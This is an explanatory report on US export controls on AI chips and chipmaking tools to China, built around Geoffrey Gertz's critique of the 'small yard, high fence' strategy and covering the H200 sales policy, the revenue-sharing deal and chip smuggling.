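# Geoffrey Gertz on US Export Controls on AI Chips and Chipmaking Tools to China

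## What do the US chip controls restrict, and who is Geoffrey Gertz?

Geoffrey Gertz is a senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and a former White House official who writes about technology, trade and national security. One of his main subjects is the export controls that the United States has used since October 2022 to restrict China's access to advanced computer chips and the machines that make them. An export control is a rule that forbids sending a good, technology or service abroad without a government licence. Gertz accepts the controls' aim of keeping a lead over China in the most important technologies, but he criticizes the strategy behind them. In a New York Times essay, *Goodbye to Small Yard, High Fence* (2024), he argued that the Biden administration's goals of changing the terms of technology competition with China and preserving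 the global economic order were "inherently in conflict."

Gertz came to the subject through international economics, as a fellow in the Global Economy and Development program at the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank. He then went into government. At the State Department he advised on digital regulation and cross-border data flows. At the White House he was director for international economics, jointly at the National Security Council and the National Economic Council, and his portfolio included emerging technology and digital policy. He therefore worked on emerging technology inside the administration whose strategy he later criticised, but neither CNAS (2024), in announcing his appointment that April, nor Just Security's *Geoffrey Gertz* author page credits him with any part in drafting the chip controls. Since May 2024, when CNAS released *Welcome to Derisky Business*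 (2024), he has also hosted a podcast on economic security with Emily Kilcrease, who directs his program at CNAS.

### How a control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. Whether an American company may sell a powerful processor to a customer in Shanghai depends on what the chip can do, who the customer is, and how BIS treats the license application.

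The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled goods, the Commerce Control List, and describes many of the items on it by measurable performance. The first of the modern chip rules, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), added an entry for high-performance chips and another for computers that contain them. In practice, the chip entry covers the leading AI chips, which are processors built for the calculations that train and run AI models. The original threshold covered both how much calculation a chip could do and how fast it could exchange data with other chips (its interconnect speed). The rule included interconnect speed because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips working together, and a fast chip that communicates slowly is less useful in such a group.

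Exporters need a licence for a chip over the threshold, and their chances of getting one depend heavily on the instructions BIS gives its reviewers. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse by default unless the exporter gives them a reason to approve. Under "case-by-case review", they weigh each application on its merits, and under a "presumption of approval", they approve by default. BIS can therefore switch from blocking nearly all exports of a chip to allowing them, or the reverse, without changing the technical threshold. It chose the presumption of denial for most of the chips in the 2022 rule.

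The restrictions also depend on the customer. BIS maintains an Entity List of foreign organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence. In 2022 it widened the restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on the list. Officials had tied four of them to supercomputers believed to be used for nuclear weapons work, and had listed five others over very large-scale computing with military links.

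Many of the controlled chips are made abroad, so the controls would achieve little if they stopped at the American border. The foreign direct product rule extends them to certain goods made in other countries with American technology, software or tools. A factory in Taiwan that uses American equipment to make an advanced chip for a Chinese buyer may need permission from Washington, even though the chip never passes through the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security writes a separate version of the rule for each combination of goods, destinations and users that concerns it, rather than claiming authority over everything made this way, according to its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

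The controls cover people as well as goods. American citizens and companies need a licence to support the production of advanced chips at certain Chinese factories, even if nothing they supply is on the control list.

### The rules of 2022, 2023 and 2024

Before 2022, Washington mostly restricted Chinese technology companies one at a time. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes the first Trump administration's approach as "actor-based". The administration put companies such as Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics group, on the Entity List, and in 2020 it expanded the foreign direct product rule to stop foreign factories from using American technology to make chips for Huawei. The rule of 7 October 2022 instead applied to a class of technology and to the whole of China, regardless of the buyer.

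It also covered both ways in which China could get advanced chips. One was to buy them. The other was to make them, and here BIS restricted chipmaking tools, the machines that manufacture chips. (The most important are lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon.) The announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), set out which Chinese factories the restrictions would reach:

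- factories making logic chips, the kind that do calculations, at the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or better (a smaller number means a more advanced process);
- factories making DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometres or less;
- factories making NAND flash, used for storage, with 128 layers or more.

Licence applications for Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial. BIS reviewed applications for multinationals' plants in China case by case, and it issued a temporary licence so that some production there for customers outside China could continue. The rule took effect in stages over two weeks. BIS later defended the short timeline, saying that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

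Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, soon found a legal way to keep selling them in China. The 2022 control covered a chip only if it crossed both parts of the threshold, so Nvidia reduced the interconnect speed and left the processing power largely unchanged. Its A800 and H800, made for Chinese customers, had an interconnect speed of 400 gigabytes a second, according to the Congressional Research Service, below the limit of 600. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

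In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and a companion rule on chipmaking tools. The chip rule dropped interconnect speed as a criterion and added "performance density", which is processing performance divided by chip area. Tim Fist, then a fellow at CNAS, explained the reasoning in a collection of CNAS reactions (2023), published before Gertz arrived. Buyers could get around the old rule by combining a larger number of weaker chips into an equally powerful system, and a density measure makes that harder. Fist also noted that designers could try to get around the new rule by adding useless silicon to a chip, which would increase its area and lower its performance density. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the rules from CSIS, another Washington think tank, puts the new processing threshold at 1,600,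 down from 4,800. This is a slight simplification, because the lower figure applies only to chips that also have high performance density.

The controls now covered the A800 and H800. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told companies that if they redesigned a chip to get around the limits and give China AI capability, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

The 2023 rule also extended the chip controls to more than 40 additional countries to limit diversion. Diversion is the movement of a legally exported chip, by smuggling or otherwise, to a user or country that isn't allowed to have it. A licence requirement for China alone would leave every neighbouring country as a possible route. BIS set a presumption of approval for most of the added countries, so the aim was more to monitor sales than to stop them. But foreign branches of companies headquartered in China, or in another country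 under a US arms embargo, faced a presumption of denial wherever they were.

In December 2024 BIS barred sales to China of all but the older versions of high-bandwidth memory. An AI chip can calculate only as fast as data reaches it, and processors had become much faster than the memory that supplies them. High-bandwidth memory eases this problem by stacking layers of memory right next to the processor. According to CSIS, it moves 3.35 terabytes a second, more than 130 times the 25 gigabytes of traditional memory. It was an attractive target because it is hard to make and only three companies, SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States, shared the whole market in 2023.

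The same package added 140 Chinese organisations to the Entity List, including toolmakers, chip factories and investment firms. It also extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking tools. Until then, a toolmaker that could not ship certain equipment to a Chinese factory from the United States could legally ship it from a plant elsewhere, as long as no Americans took part.

The US has since loosened some controls and tightened others. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review of licence applications for some chips bound for China. A November 2026 rule, which McGuire describes in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), requires licences for sales to five more countries and stops Chinese customers from renting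 large quantities of chips they are not allowed to buy.

The complexity and repeated revision of the controls matter for Gertz's argument. BIS got so many complaints about complexity that it answered them at length in the 2023 rule, and in 2024 it conceded that "calibrated" controls tend to be more complex than broad ones. It wanted to stop advanced chips without restricting ordinary trade, which requires defining which chips count as advanced, and every definition so far has needed revision.

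### What the controls are for

The official case for the controls rests on compute, the computing power available for training and running AI models. Building a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes thousands of the best processors and a lot of fast memory. Data and software are easy to copy and send abroad, but chips are physical objects that very few companies can make. The rest of the supply chain also depends on a few companies, nearly all in the United States or allied countries. CSIS names Nvidia and AMD among the chip designers, Synopsys and Cadence in chip-design software, and ASML of the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron of Japan and the American firms Applied Materials and Lam Research in chipmaking tools. The controls deny China the chips, then the tools to make chips, then the components to make those tools.

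That concentration made the controls possible. The administration's reasons for wanting them are clearest in a speech that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave three weeks before the first rule. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", aiming to stay a couple of generations ahead while letting China buy older technology. He judged this no longer adequate and said the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. He thought the sanctions on Russia earlier that year had shown that export controls could wear down an adversary's forces over time as well as keep new technology from them.

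The administration also had a gentler phrase for the policy, "small yard, high fence", which meant tight restrictions on a few sensitive technologies while other trade with China stayed open. The two slogans fit together awkwardly, because "small yard" limits how much to restrict, while "as large of a lead as possible" has no obvious stopping point. In *"As Large of a Lead as Possible"?* (2024), Florian Klumpp and Jakob Hensing of the Global Public Policy Institute, a German think tank, concluded that the slogan about the lead described Biden's policy better.

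It is also unclear whom the controls are meant to slow down. The stated target is China's military. In the 2022 rule, BIS said it meant to limit AI and supercomputing "for uses that are contrary to U.S. national security", and it listed nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles, radar jamming and battlefield planning among those uses, along with mass surveillance. But the rule also restricts sales to civilian buyers, such as hospitals and shopping sites. BIS's reason was that China's government, under a policy of "military-civil fusion", sets out to remove the barriers between civilian and military research, so an American exporter often cannot tell where a chip will end up. If officials cannot tell military buyers from civilian ones, they have to refuse nearly all of them.

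So a purely military aim can justify a control on the whole country. But the rules also had a wider aim, which became clearer with each one. In 2023 BIS treated advanced AI models as a danger in themselves, since they could help design weapons. The next year it added that such models might help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction and support powerful cyberattacks. By then the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, told clients that the purpose was to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry, a purpose that applies regardless of who in China uses the technology.

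The distinction matters because each aim needs its own test. If the target is the military, the test is whether the armed forces and weapons laboratories get the chips they need. A few hundred smuggled processors could be a serious failure if they reached the wrong laboratory, and outsiders can observe very little of this. If the target is frontier AI as a whole, a few hundred chips hardly matter, and the test is how far the best Chinese models trail the American ones and how much compute each country has. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), an analysis by a research firm that specialises in China, applies the second kind of test, judging policies by the ratio between the compute installed in the United States and the total available to Chinese firms. A Chinese chatbot that nearly matched the best American one would be a bad result on the second test but would be little evidence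 about China's missiles.

Gertz's essay contains both ideas. He describes the yard as a narrow set of technologies "with military applications", and a few lines later he counts the need for the largest possible lead among the pressures the administration had to balance. The meaning of his claim that the policy was falling short therefore depends on which idea the reader has in mind.

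## Why does Gertz say "small yard, high fence" failed, and does the evidence agree?

In December 2024, weeks before the Biden administration left office, Gertz wrote in The New York Times that its strategy "made sense at first" as an attempt to stay well ahead of China in the most important technologies without cutting every meaningful economic tie. But he argued that the administration could not have both "a fundamental shift in the geopolitics of technology competition" and an undisturbed world economy. By then, in his view, the contradictions were "piling up" and the administration was falling short on both goals.

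A government that compromises between conflicting goals will probably miss both, but so will one that has compatible goals and enforces its rules poorly. So even if Gertz is right that the controls fell short, his explanation of why they did needs separate support.

### Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

We can't directly measure the effect of the controls because we can't observe how China would have developed if it had bought American chips freely since 2022. Comparing China before and after the controls doesn't work either, because other things affected the results. Chinese companies stockpiled chips while they could, ordering more than $5 billion worth from Nvidia for 2023 and 2024, and those chips kept working after the rules tightened. Meanwhile, American companies were spending heavily on data centres, and developers everywhere were learning to get more out of each chip.

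The Cold War shows how long this kind of uncertainty can last. From 1949 the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study co-written by the political scientist Michael Mastanduno, compares CoCom with the controls on China. In 1978 the head of the Pentagon's control programme estimated that restrictions on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Pentagon later calculated that Soviet spies and front companies had helped cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 within a decade. Yet the leading study of the question concludes only that the embargo "probably" held back Soviet military technology. The Soviet economy was so bad at absorbing new technology that historians still struggle to separate the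 effect of the embargo from that of central planning.

Each measure therefore captures only part of what people want to know about whether the chip controls work. The most quotable evidence that they do comes from DeepSeek's founder, who admitted that chip controls were his company's biggest constraint. CNAS (2025) cited this admission when defending the policy as a "speed bump" rather than a brick wall. It is good evidence that DeepSeek wanted more chips than it could get, but weaker evidence of how much further the company would have gone with them. A founder who would like the controls lifted also has some reason to stress the burden.

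A second measure is chip performance. Writing on the Hudson Institute's website, David Feith estimated that Nvidia's best AI chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, then three months on the market, still trailed Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. Feith credits the controls with a significant part of this gap. He may well be right, but Chinese chipmakers were already behind when the controls began, so the gap alone doesn't measure the controls' effect.

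Total compute is closer to what the controls are meant to change. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* treats them as one half of a strategy for widening the compute gap: export controls squeeze China's supply while industrial policy and foreign partnerships expand America's. Rhodium Group modelled that gap under two policies. Under the looser one, Chinese companies may rent American compute through the big American cloud providers. Under the tighter one, Washington enforces its limits on smuggling and remote access (the use of chips in another country's data centre over the internet) and stops licensing sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. The tighter policy would double the American lead in 2027, from 6 times China's compute to 12 times. By 2030 the result depends heavily on how fast China expands its own chip production:

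| American compute as a multiple of China's, 2030 | Looser controls | Tighter controls |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese chip production grows slowly | 5 times | 17 times |
| Chinese chip production grows quickly | 3 times | 5 times |

These forecasts rest on guesses about Chinese factories, but they help in assessing the most common complaint against the controls, which is that they push China to build its own chip industry. If the complaint is completely right, so that Chinese chipmaking grows fast under tight controls and slowly under loose ones, the United States ends up with five times China's compute under either policy. If it is wrong, and Chinese chipmaking grows at the same pace under both, tight controls leave the United States further ahead, whether that pace is fast or slow. On these numbers, tight controls might give the United States no larger a lead in compute by 2030 than loose ones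 would, but they wouldn't give it a smaller one.

The case for Gertz's pessimism is stronger when the measure is AI models. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) rated the G7 countries and their partners dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure, but rated the two sides level in AI models. That combination would be hard to explain if compute alone determined how good each side's models were.

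One explanation, from Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), is that AI depends less on hardware than Cold War computers did, whose performance depended on it almost entirely. AI developers can also improve their models with more efficient algorithms, better model designs and cheaper ways of running a finished model. The paper says DeepSeek made up for worse chips by managing memory more cleverly and training on synthetic data, meaning data generated by other models. Chatham House concludes that chips are no longer a permanent chokepoint, and adds that the AI race depends increasingly on who can get AI into wide use, for which smaller models are often good enough.

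DeepSeek's R1 model is weaker evidence that the controls failed than it first appeared. The company released R1 in January 2025, within weeks of Gertz's essay. Experts ranked the model with OpenAI's, and Nvidia's market value fell by $600 billion, the largest one-day loss any American company had suffered. But DeepSeek had used H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China legally until October 2023, so R1 shows what a very good team could do with chips that the first version of the rules allowed. Efficient methods also don't remove an advantage in hardware, since an American laboratory can apply the same methods on many more chips. Chatham House itself accepts that the controls probably limit Chinese companies' computing resources, but it disputes the belief that limiting chips is enough.

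Comparing finished models also misses a disadvantage for Chinese companies. *Hard Then, Harder Now* quotes one expert who estimated that a Chinese company might need 3,000 or more H800s to match the results an American company gets from 1,000 H100s. The Chinese company can still build the model, but it pays more for chips and electricity and has less compute left for experiments and serving customers.

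The evidence supports a fairly modest version of the first half of Gertz's verdict. The controls have made compute scarcer and more expensive in China, but they have not fundamentally shifted the competition, at least not in model quality. That result can satisfy someone who expected the controls only to slow China down, but Sullivan had asked for as large a lead as possible.

Public evidence on the narrower military aim is limited and not very encouraging. *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites a newspaper investigation that found more than a dozen state-affiliated organisations buying restricted chips, and it describes how the Chinese military has used such chips in modelling for nuclear weapons and stealth technology.

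### Why the yard kept growing

In October 2024 Sullivan still said that the yard was small and that "we're not looking to expand it needlessly", according to Medill on the Hill's *Sullivan reiterates de-risking instead of decoupling Chinese trade, underscores export controls* (2024). The December package of new controls came less than two months later.

Mastanduno's study suggests that this was predictable. CoCom also began with a promise to restrict only what mattered militarily, but its list grew anyway, partly because civilian and military technology are hard to separate. In the 1970s American officials moved from controlling products to controlling the know-how behind them, which has both civilian and military uses. A 1976 report for the Pentagon argued that even commercial computers should be controlled, because using them would improve the "cultural preparedness" of the Soviets for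 advanced technology. That argument could apply to almost any technology. China's policy of military-civil fusion now creates the same pressure to expand controls, and some members of Congress have taken this reasoning as far as calling for an end to all trade.

Foreign policy crises also expanded the Cold War control list. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, American politicians were furious to learn that the invading army had used trucks from a plant with Western equipment, which nobody had previously thought strategic. Similarly, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, Washington put six Chinese aerospace firms on the Entity List. Domestic politics also favors toughness, because an official who blocks a harmless sale rarely faces consequences, whereas one who approves a harmful sale may have to explain it to Congress. In the 1980s such caution kept personal computers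 under export controls when, as *The Economist* put it, anybody could buy them "at a thousand different places". A former Biden official described similar pressure to Mastanduno's team: "Every day I fought a battle to restrict the size of the yard".

Some of the growth since 2022 needs no such explanation. When BIS covered the H800, or required licences in countries that smugglers might use, it was trying to make the original restriction work, which repairs the fence without enlarging the yard. But Paul Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, points out that the yard can grow without any new rule. When BIS set its threshold for logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres in 2022, the leading manufacturers were already at 7 and 5. BIS hasn't moved the threshold as the industry has advanced, so the controls cover more and more technology that the industry no longer considers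 advanced. Triolo also counts over a thousand Chinese firms added to the Entity List since 2022, and complains that officials described biotechnology and green technology as national security concerns alongside chips, which took in entire supply chains.

Triolo would move the line to 3 or 2 nanometres, treat only Nvidia's newest chip designs as cutting-edge, and lift the controls on memory. He is a partner in a consultancy, DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, and a fellow of the Asia Society, and Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* places him in a "growing chorus of industry-aligned analysts and consultants". His facts about the thresholds don't depend on his clients, but his remedy goes well beyond tidier drafting. A line that moves with the industry keeps China a fixed distance behind, which is the "sliding scale" Sullivan set out to abolish in 2022. If the aim is the largest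 possible lead, a line that stays put while the frontier advances serves that purpose. The yard grows because the aim requires it, and this is good support for Gertz's view that the strategy's goals conflicted from the start.

Sullivan (2026) still calls "small yard, high fence" the best approach in *The Tech High Ground*, an article in *Foreign Affairs*, and says it is how the Biden administration handled chips. His other examples are controls on specialised biotechnology equipment and limits on American investment in Chinese quantum computing. He thinks full decoupling would be unwise, because trade in goods such as farm products and household items has benefited American families. He replies to the charge that the controls backfired by saying that China's leaders had made a domestic chip industry a top priority, and poured public money into it, before anyone considered the controls.

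That is a fair answer about the Chinese government's intentions, but it is less convincing about Chinese companies. Triolo argues that a Chinese factory cut off from American tools has to buy Chinese ones, which gives local toolmakers the customers and practice they lacked. Beijing could want this for years without getting it, as long as Chinese manufacturers preferred American tools. Sullivan's test for what belongs in the yard is whether a technology will "define national security and strategic competition", which officials could use to justify a short list or a very long one.

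In 2024, Gertz had a weaker case that the controls were disrupting the world economy than that the yard was growing. China remained the largest trading partner of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The costs up to then fell mainly on particular companies. Triolo cites an April 2024 New York Fed study that found significant costs for the American firms that make the controlled technologies. The serious shock came in April 2025, when Beijing began requiring licences to export seven rare earth elements and the magnets made from them, which carmakers and missile manufacturers need. Triolo treats this as a response to the chip controls, while Sullivan attributes China's cut-offs of rare earths to trade disputes. The timing supports Sullivan's explanation, since the licensing began two and a half years after the first chip rule and in the middle of a tariff war. But Beijing had previously restricted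 other minerals in response to chip controls, so the controls were probably part of the cause.

### Did Trump use the tools "at full force"?

Gertz also predicted that the incoming Trump team would take the tools that Biden's officials had built but were "reluctant to employ broadly" and "unleash them at full force", causing significant economic disruption.

Gertz looked right for a few months. In early 2025 the Trump administration added 80 Chinese firms to the Entity List. That spring it restricted sales of chip-design software and of Nvidia's H20, a chip made to comply with the earlier rules, and called for worldwide limits on the use of Huawei's chips. But the record was mixed even then, because in May Trump also scrapped the AI Diffusion Rule, Biden's plan for restricting access to American AI chips around the world. The economic disruption also occurred, although tariffs caused much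 of it. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, published that September, says that Gertz "correctly anticipated" the new administration's behaviour.

By then the administration had already begun to loosen its controls. In August Trump allowed sales of the H20 and the design software again, reportedly in return for looser Chinese controls on critical minerals. The administration later suspended its Affiliates Rule, which had extended the Entity List to companies owned by listed firms. According to Henrietta Levin in Foreign Affairs, the United States also agreed not to impose new export controls aimed specifically at Chinese entities. In December Trump approved sales of the more powerful H200. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reported that by the new year the administration had effectively paused new competitive measures against China and had held back from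 punishing Chinese cyberespionage for fear of upsetting the truce.

Gertz was right that Trump would not respect the limits of the small yard. He expected only more restriction, but Trump both tightened and loosened the controls. Gertz did not anticipate a president who would treat them as something to trade.

Few people allowed for a rollback of the controls. When the administration asked for comments on its AI strategy in March 2025, no major technology company dared to propose that China should get leading American AI hardware, according to Phenomenal World (2025). Sullivan has admitted that his own team did not consider a rollback when it planned for the future of AI. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* explains part of the surprise by saying that Washington had traditionally adjusted export controls in response to threats and technology, and "never" used them as bargaining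 chips. "Never" is too strong. Mastanduno's study describes American officials in the 1970s who wanted to ease technology controls to win Soviet agreement on arms control, and companies that complained of "light switch" diplomacy as the restrictions went on and off. The Cold War therefore offers a precedent for Trump's reversal as well as the better-known precedent for an expanding list.

The reversal counts against Gertz's forecast but supports his larger argument. Once Beijing showed it could cut off minerals that American industry needed, the White House had to choose between tighter technology controls and calmer trade, and it chose calmer trade. Gertz had described this conflict, though the Biden administration faced a milder form of it.

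The direction changed again in November 2026, when a new rule restricted the remote use of advanced American chips. BIS (2026) describes the rule as written by the Treasury and the National Security Council. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a data centre anywhere may now need a licence for such chips if it provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or parents in China. A licence requirement also newly covers five countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand), with an exception for many American-owned customers. Rhodium Group calls the rule the biggest technology control of Trump's second term. It is still far from full force, because a separate policy lets exporters apply to sell H200s to China.

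## Can the United States enforce the controls, and should it sell exceptions?

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold to China, in return for the export licences they needed. In the Reuters report *Nvidia, AMD to pay 15% of China chip sale revenues to US*, Freifeld (2025) quoted Gertz calling the arrangement "wild". If selling Nvidia's H20 to China is a national security risk, Gertz said, the government shouldn't allow it. If it isn't, he asked, "why are we putting this extra penalty on the sale?"

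Gertz's dilemma overlooks that security risks come in degrees. A government might think a chip slightly dangerous and still sell it to get something it needs more. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick offered roughly this defence when he called the H20 Nvidia's "fourth-best chip" and said the sales were part of negotiations to obtain Chinese rare earths. But this doesn't explain why the government should also charge Nvidia 15%. Beijing would have had the same reason to release rare earths if Nvidia had kept all the money, and a payment to the Treasury doesn't limit what a Chinese laboratory can do with a chip. A US official also told Reuters that the administration did not think the H20 compromised national security. That is the second side of Gertz's dilemma, in which the 15% has no security purpose.

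The deal did have a fiscal rationale. Nvidia took in $17 billion from China in its fiscal year to January 2025, and AMD took in $6.2 billion in 2024, so 15% of all their sales there would come to about $3.5 billion a year. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, who advised the Commerce Department under Biden, told Reuters that the administration seemed to be trading away security protections for revenue.

The legal basis was shaky too. At the end of August, Gordon (2025) reported in *Nvidia still isn't sure if it can sell chips to China* that Nvidia regarded the 15% as an "expectation" because the government had published no regulation requiring it. Gertz had already discussed the legality with the China analyst Liza Tobin on his podcast, in CNAS's *Selling H20 Chips to China Will Come at a Cost* (2025).

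It is unclear from Gertz's August remark which side of the dilemma he believed, but he came closer to choosing in December, the month Trump approved sales of the more powerful H200. With Janet Egan, Daniel Remler and Ruby Scanlon, he wrote CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025), a set of comments on a federal programme for exporting American AI. They warned that selling H200s to China "on a significant scale" would speed up Chinese AI and help China sell its own chips abroad. Chinese factories make too few AI chips to meet demand at home, so few are left for export. Imported H200s would meet some of that demand and free Huawei's chips for foreign customers.

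The four also credited the controls with slowing China's AI development, a more favorable judgment than Gertz made in his essay a year earlier. The phrase "on a significant scale" allows for differences of degree, which his dilemma left out.

### Would sales keep China dependent?

Lutnick's second argument for selling was that Chinese companies should keep using an American "tech stack", meaning the chips and the software that runs on them. Nvidia has spent nearly two decades building CUDA, a software platform that lets programmers use its chips for large calculations. A Chinese developer who has written years of code for CUDA would have to rewrite much of it to switch to Huawei. By this argument, blocking the sale forces that developer to switch and gives Huawei a customer. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had called the controls "a failure" for this reason, according to *Nvidia,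 AMD to pay US 15% of AI chip sales to China* (Oelofse, 2025).

Egan answered this in CNAS's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (2025). She accepts that CUDA creates some lock-in, but compares a chip to a generator rather than to an electricity company. A utility can raise its prices or cut off the supply, but a generator's maker can't control what the owner powers with it or stop the owner from replacing it later. Chinese companies could therefore train models on Nvidia chips while Huawei catches up, and then switch. As evidence, she points to American labs that have already switched. Google DeepMind moved from Nvidia's chips to Google's own, and Anthropic shifted most of its computing to chips from Amazon and Google.

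Those examples show that developers can get past the software barrier. They are a weaker guide to how quickly China could do it, because Google and Amazon could offer good alternative chips in quantity and Huawei so far can't. For now, the shortage of good Chinese chips probably does more than CUDA to keep Chinese developers on Nvidia, and that shortage depends on the controls on chipmaking tools.

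Beijing's behaviour is better evidence of whether selling chips would keep China dependent on American suppliers. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) found that the H200 decision helps Chinese companies make up for their lack of compute in the short term but does not appear to have changed China's push to build its own chips. The Chinese government also discouraged purchases when Washington allowed them, which suggests it agrees with Lutnick that imports would take customers from Huawei. But a government that expects to become dependent on American chips can discourage companies from buying them, and the policy would then fail to create that dependence.

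### What the H200 rule allowed

On 13 January 2026 BIS published the rule that made H200 sales possible. It capped exports of each chip to China at half the number already bought for use in the United States. Egan and her colleague James Sanders analyzed the cap in CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026). Because chips differ in computing power, they converted the totals into "H200-equivalents", the number of H200s that would provide the same compute.

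| Step in the estimate | Quantity |
|---|---|
| H200s that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 | 2 million |
| Share for use in the United States (85%) | 1.7 million |
| Limit for China (half the American share) | 850,000 |
| Limit including AMD's MI325X | about 890,000 H200-equivalents |
| Chinese factories' output in 2026 | about 390,000 H200-equivalents |

On these figures, China could buy more than twice as much compute as its own factories would make that year. The total is about twice the capacity of the world's largest data centre at the time, and close to the total compute OpenAI was using.

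Two of the inputs are rough. Nvidia doesn't publish its H200 sales by country, so the 85% comes from an estimate of where the world's AI supercomputers are, excluding China. The figure for Chinese output is the average of two very different forecasts. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, expected Huawei to make 300,000 of its 910C chips, while Bloomberg expected 600,000 plus 100,000 of a newer model. Those forecasts are equivalent to roughly 230,000 and 550,000 H200s, so the cap would equal between about 1.6 and 4 times Chinese production, which is a large addition even at the low end.

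The cap could also change. Egan and Sanders assumed that the administration would license only the two chips on which it collects a fee. If it licensed every chip the rule made eligible, they estimated, the total would be 2.3 million H200-equivalents. BIS can also change the rule or approve exports above the threshold.

The fee had risen to 25%, and this time the administration had a way to collect it. The Constitution restricts taxes on exports, so the administration taxed the chips as imports. The rule requires a laboratory in the United States to test each chip before it goes to China, so chips made in Taiwan must enter the country first, and a presidential proclamation put a 25% import tariff on them. The test also helps confirm that a chip matches its licence application.

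Exporters must also certify that sales to China won't delay American orders. Egan and Sanders doubt that anyone could do this credibly. Nvidia's H200 and its newer Blackwell chips need the same manufacturing process at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them, and TSMC's chief executive had said that its advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand. Both chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which SK Hynix had sold out through 2026. Howell, in *Export Controls*, a commentary for CSIS, replies that the manufacturing and packaging limits on the H200 are distinct from those on newer chips, so making H200s need not reduce production of the newer ones. He may be right about packaging, but a memory shortage would affect both.

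Permission to sell H200s did not lead to deliveries, at least at first. Chinese customs officials reportedly told shipping agents in January that the chips could not enter the country, and the government told technology companies to buy them only when "necessary". It published no formal ban and reportedly discussed exemptions for universities and research. In *The Future of Nvidia's H200 in China*, a CSIS podcast, Allen treated this as a decision to block imports. Egan and Sanders thought the vagueness helped Beijing by sustaining demand for Huawei's chips and giving it something to bargain with before Trump and Xi met. The 890,000 figure is therefore an estimate of what Washington was willing to sell, and China's actual purchases also depended on Beijing.

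### How restricted chips reach Chinese users

Gertz has said little in public about smuggling. Most of the evidence comes from others, including Grunewald and Fist (2025) in the CNAS working paper *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*.

The simplest way to evade the controls is for a company in a country where Nvidia may sell freely to buy the chips and resell them to China. Nobody declares these shipments, so the known cases give only a minimum. On the day Trump approved H200 sales, according to ChinaTalk's *Trump to Sell H200s to China*, American authorities announced that they had broken up a $160 million smuggling operation. If a chip costs about $30,000, that is a little over 5,000 chips, or less than 1% of what the January rule would let China buy legally. Chatham House judges that the grey market is growing faster than the regulatory system meant to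 contain it.

Shell companies do more damage, because the paperwork can look legal. In late 2024 researchers found that Huawei had probably used Sophgo as a front to get nearly three million chips from TSMC for its Ascend 910B processor. Huawei had been on the Entity List for years, but TSMC's customer on paper was Sophgo, and the list works only if the seller knows who the customer really is.

A Chinese company can also buy through a subsidiary abroad. The 2023 rule already covered these subsidiaries, and BIS issued guidance on them in May 2026.

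American officials have even less information about chips once they are legally inside China. The H200 rule bars military users and requires exporters to certify that none will get access. But a buyer can pass chips to somebody else after delivery, and Chinese law requires companies to help the military and security services. Checks on ownership would miss many military suppliers. Egan and Sanders cite research by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found that nearly three-quarters of the organisations that won several AI contracts from the Chinese military were civilian firms reporting no state ownership.

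Chips that report their own location would help, and Nvidia has reportedly developed technology that begins to make this possible. BIS could then notice when a chip sold to a data centre in Malaysia turned up in Shenzhen. But a chip's location doesn't show who is using it over the internet. To control remote use, the H200 rule relies on exporters to collect descriptions of how their customers screen users. In practice, a company like Alibaba would have to report its own clients to Washington, possibly against the wishes of the Chinese government. Egan and Sanders call this unrealistic.

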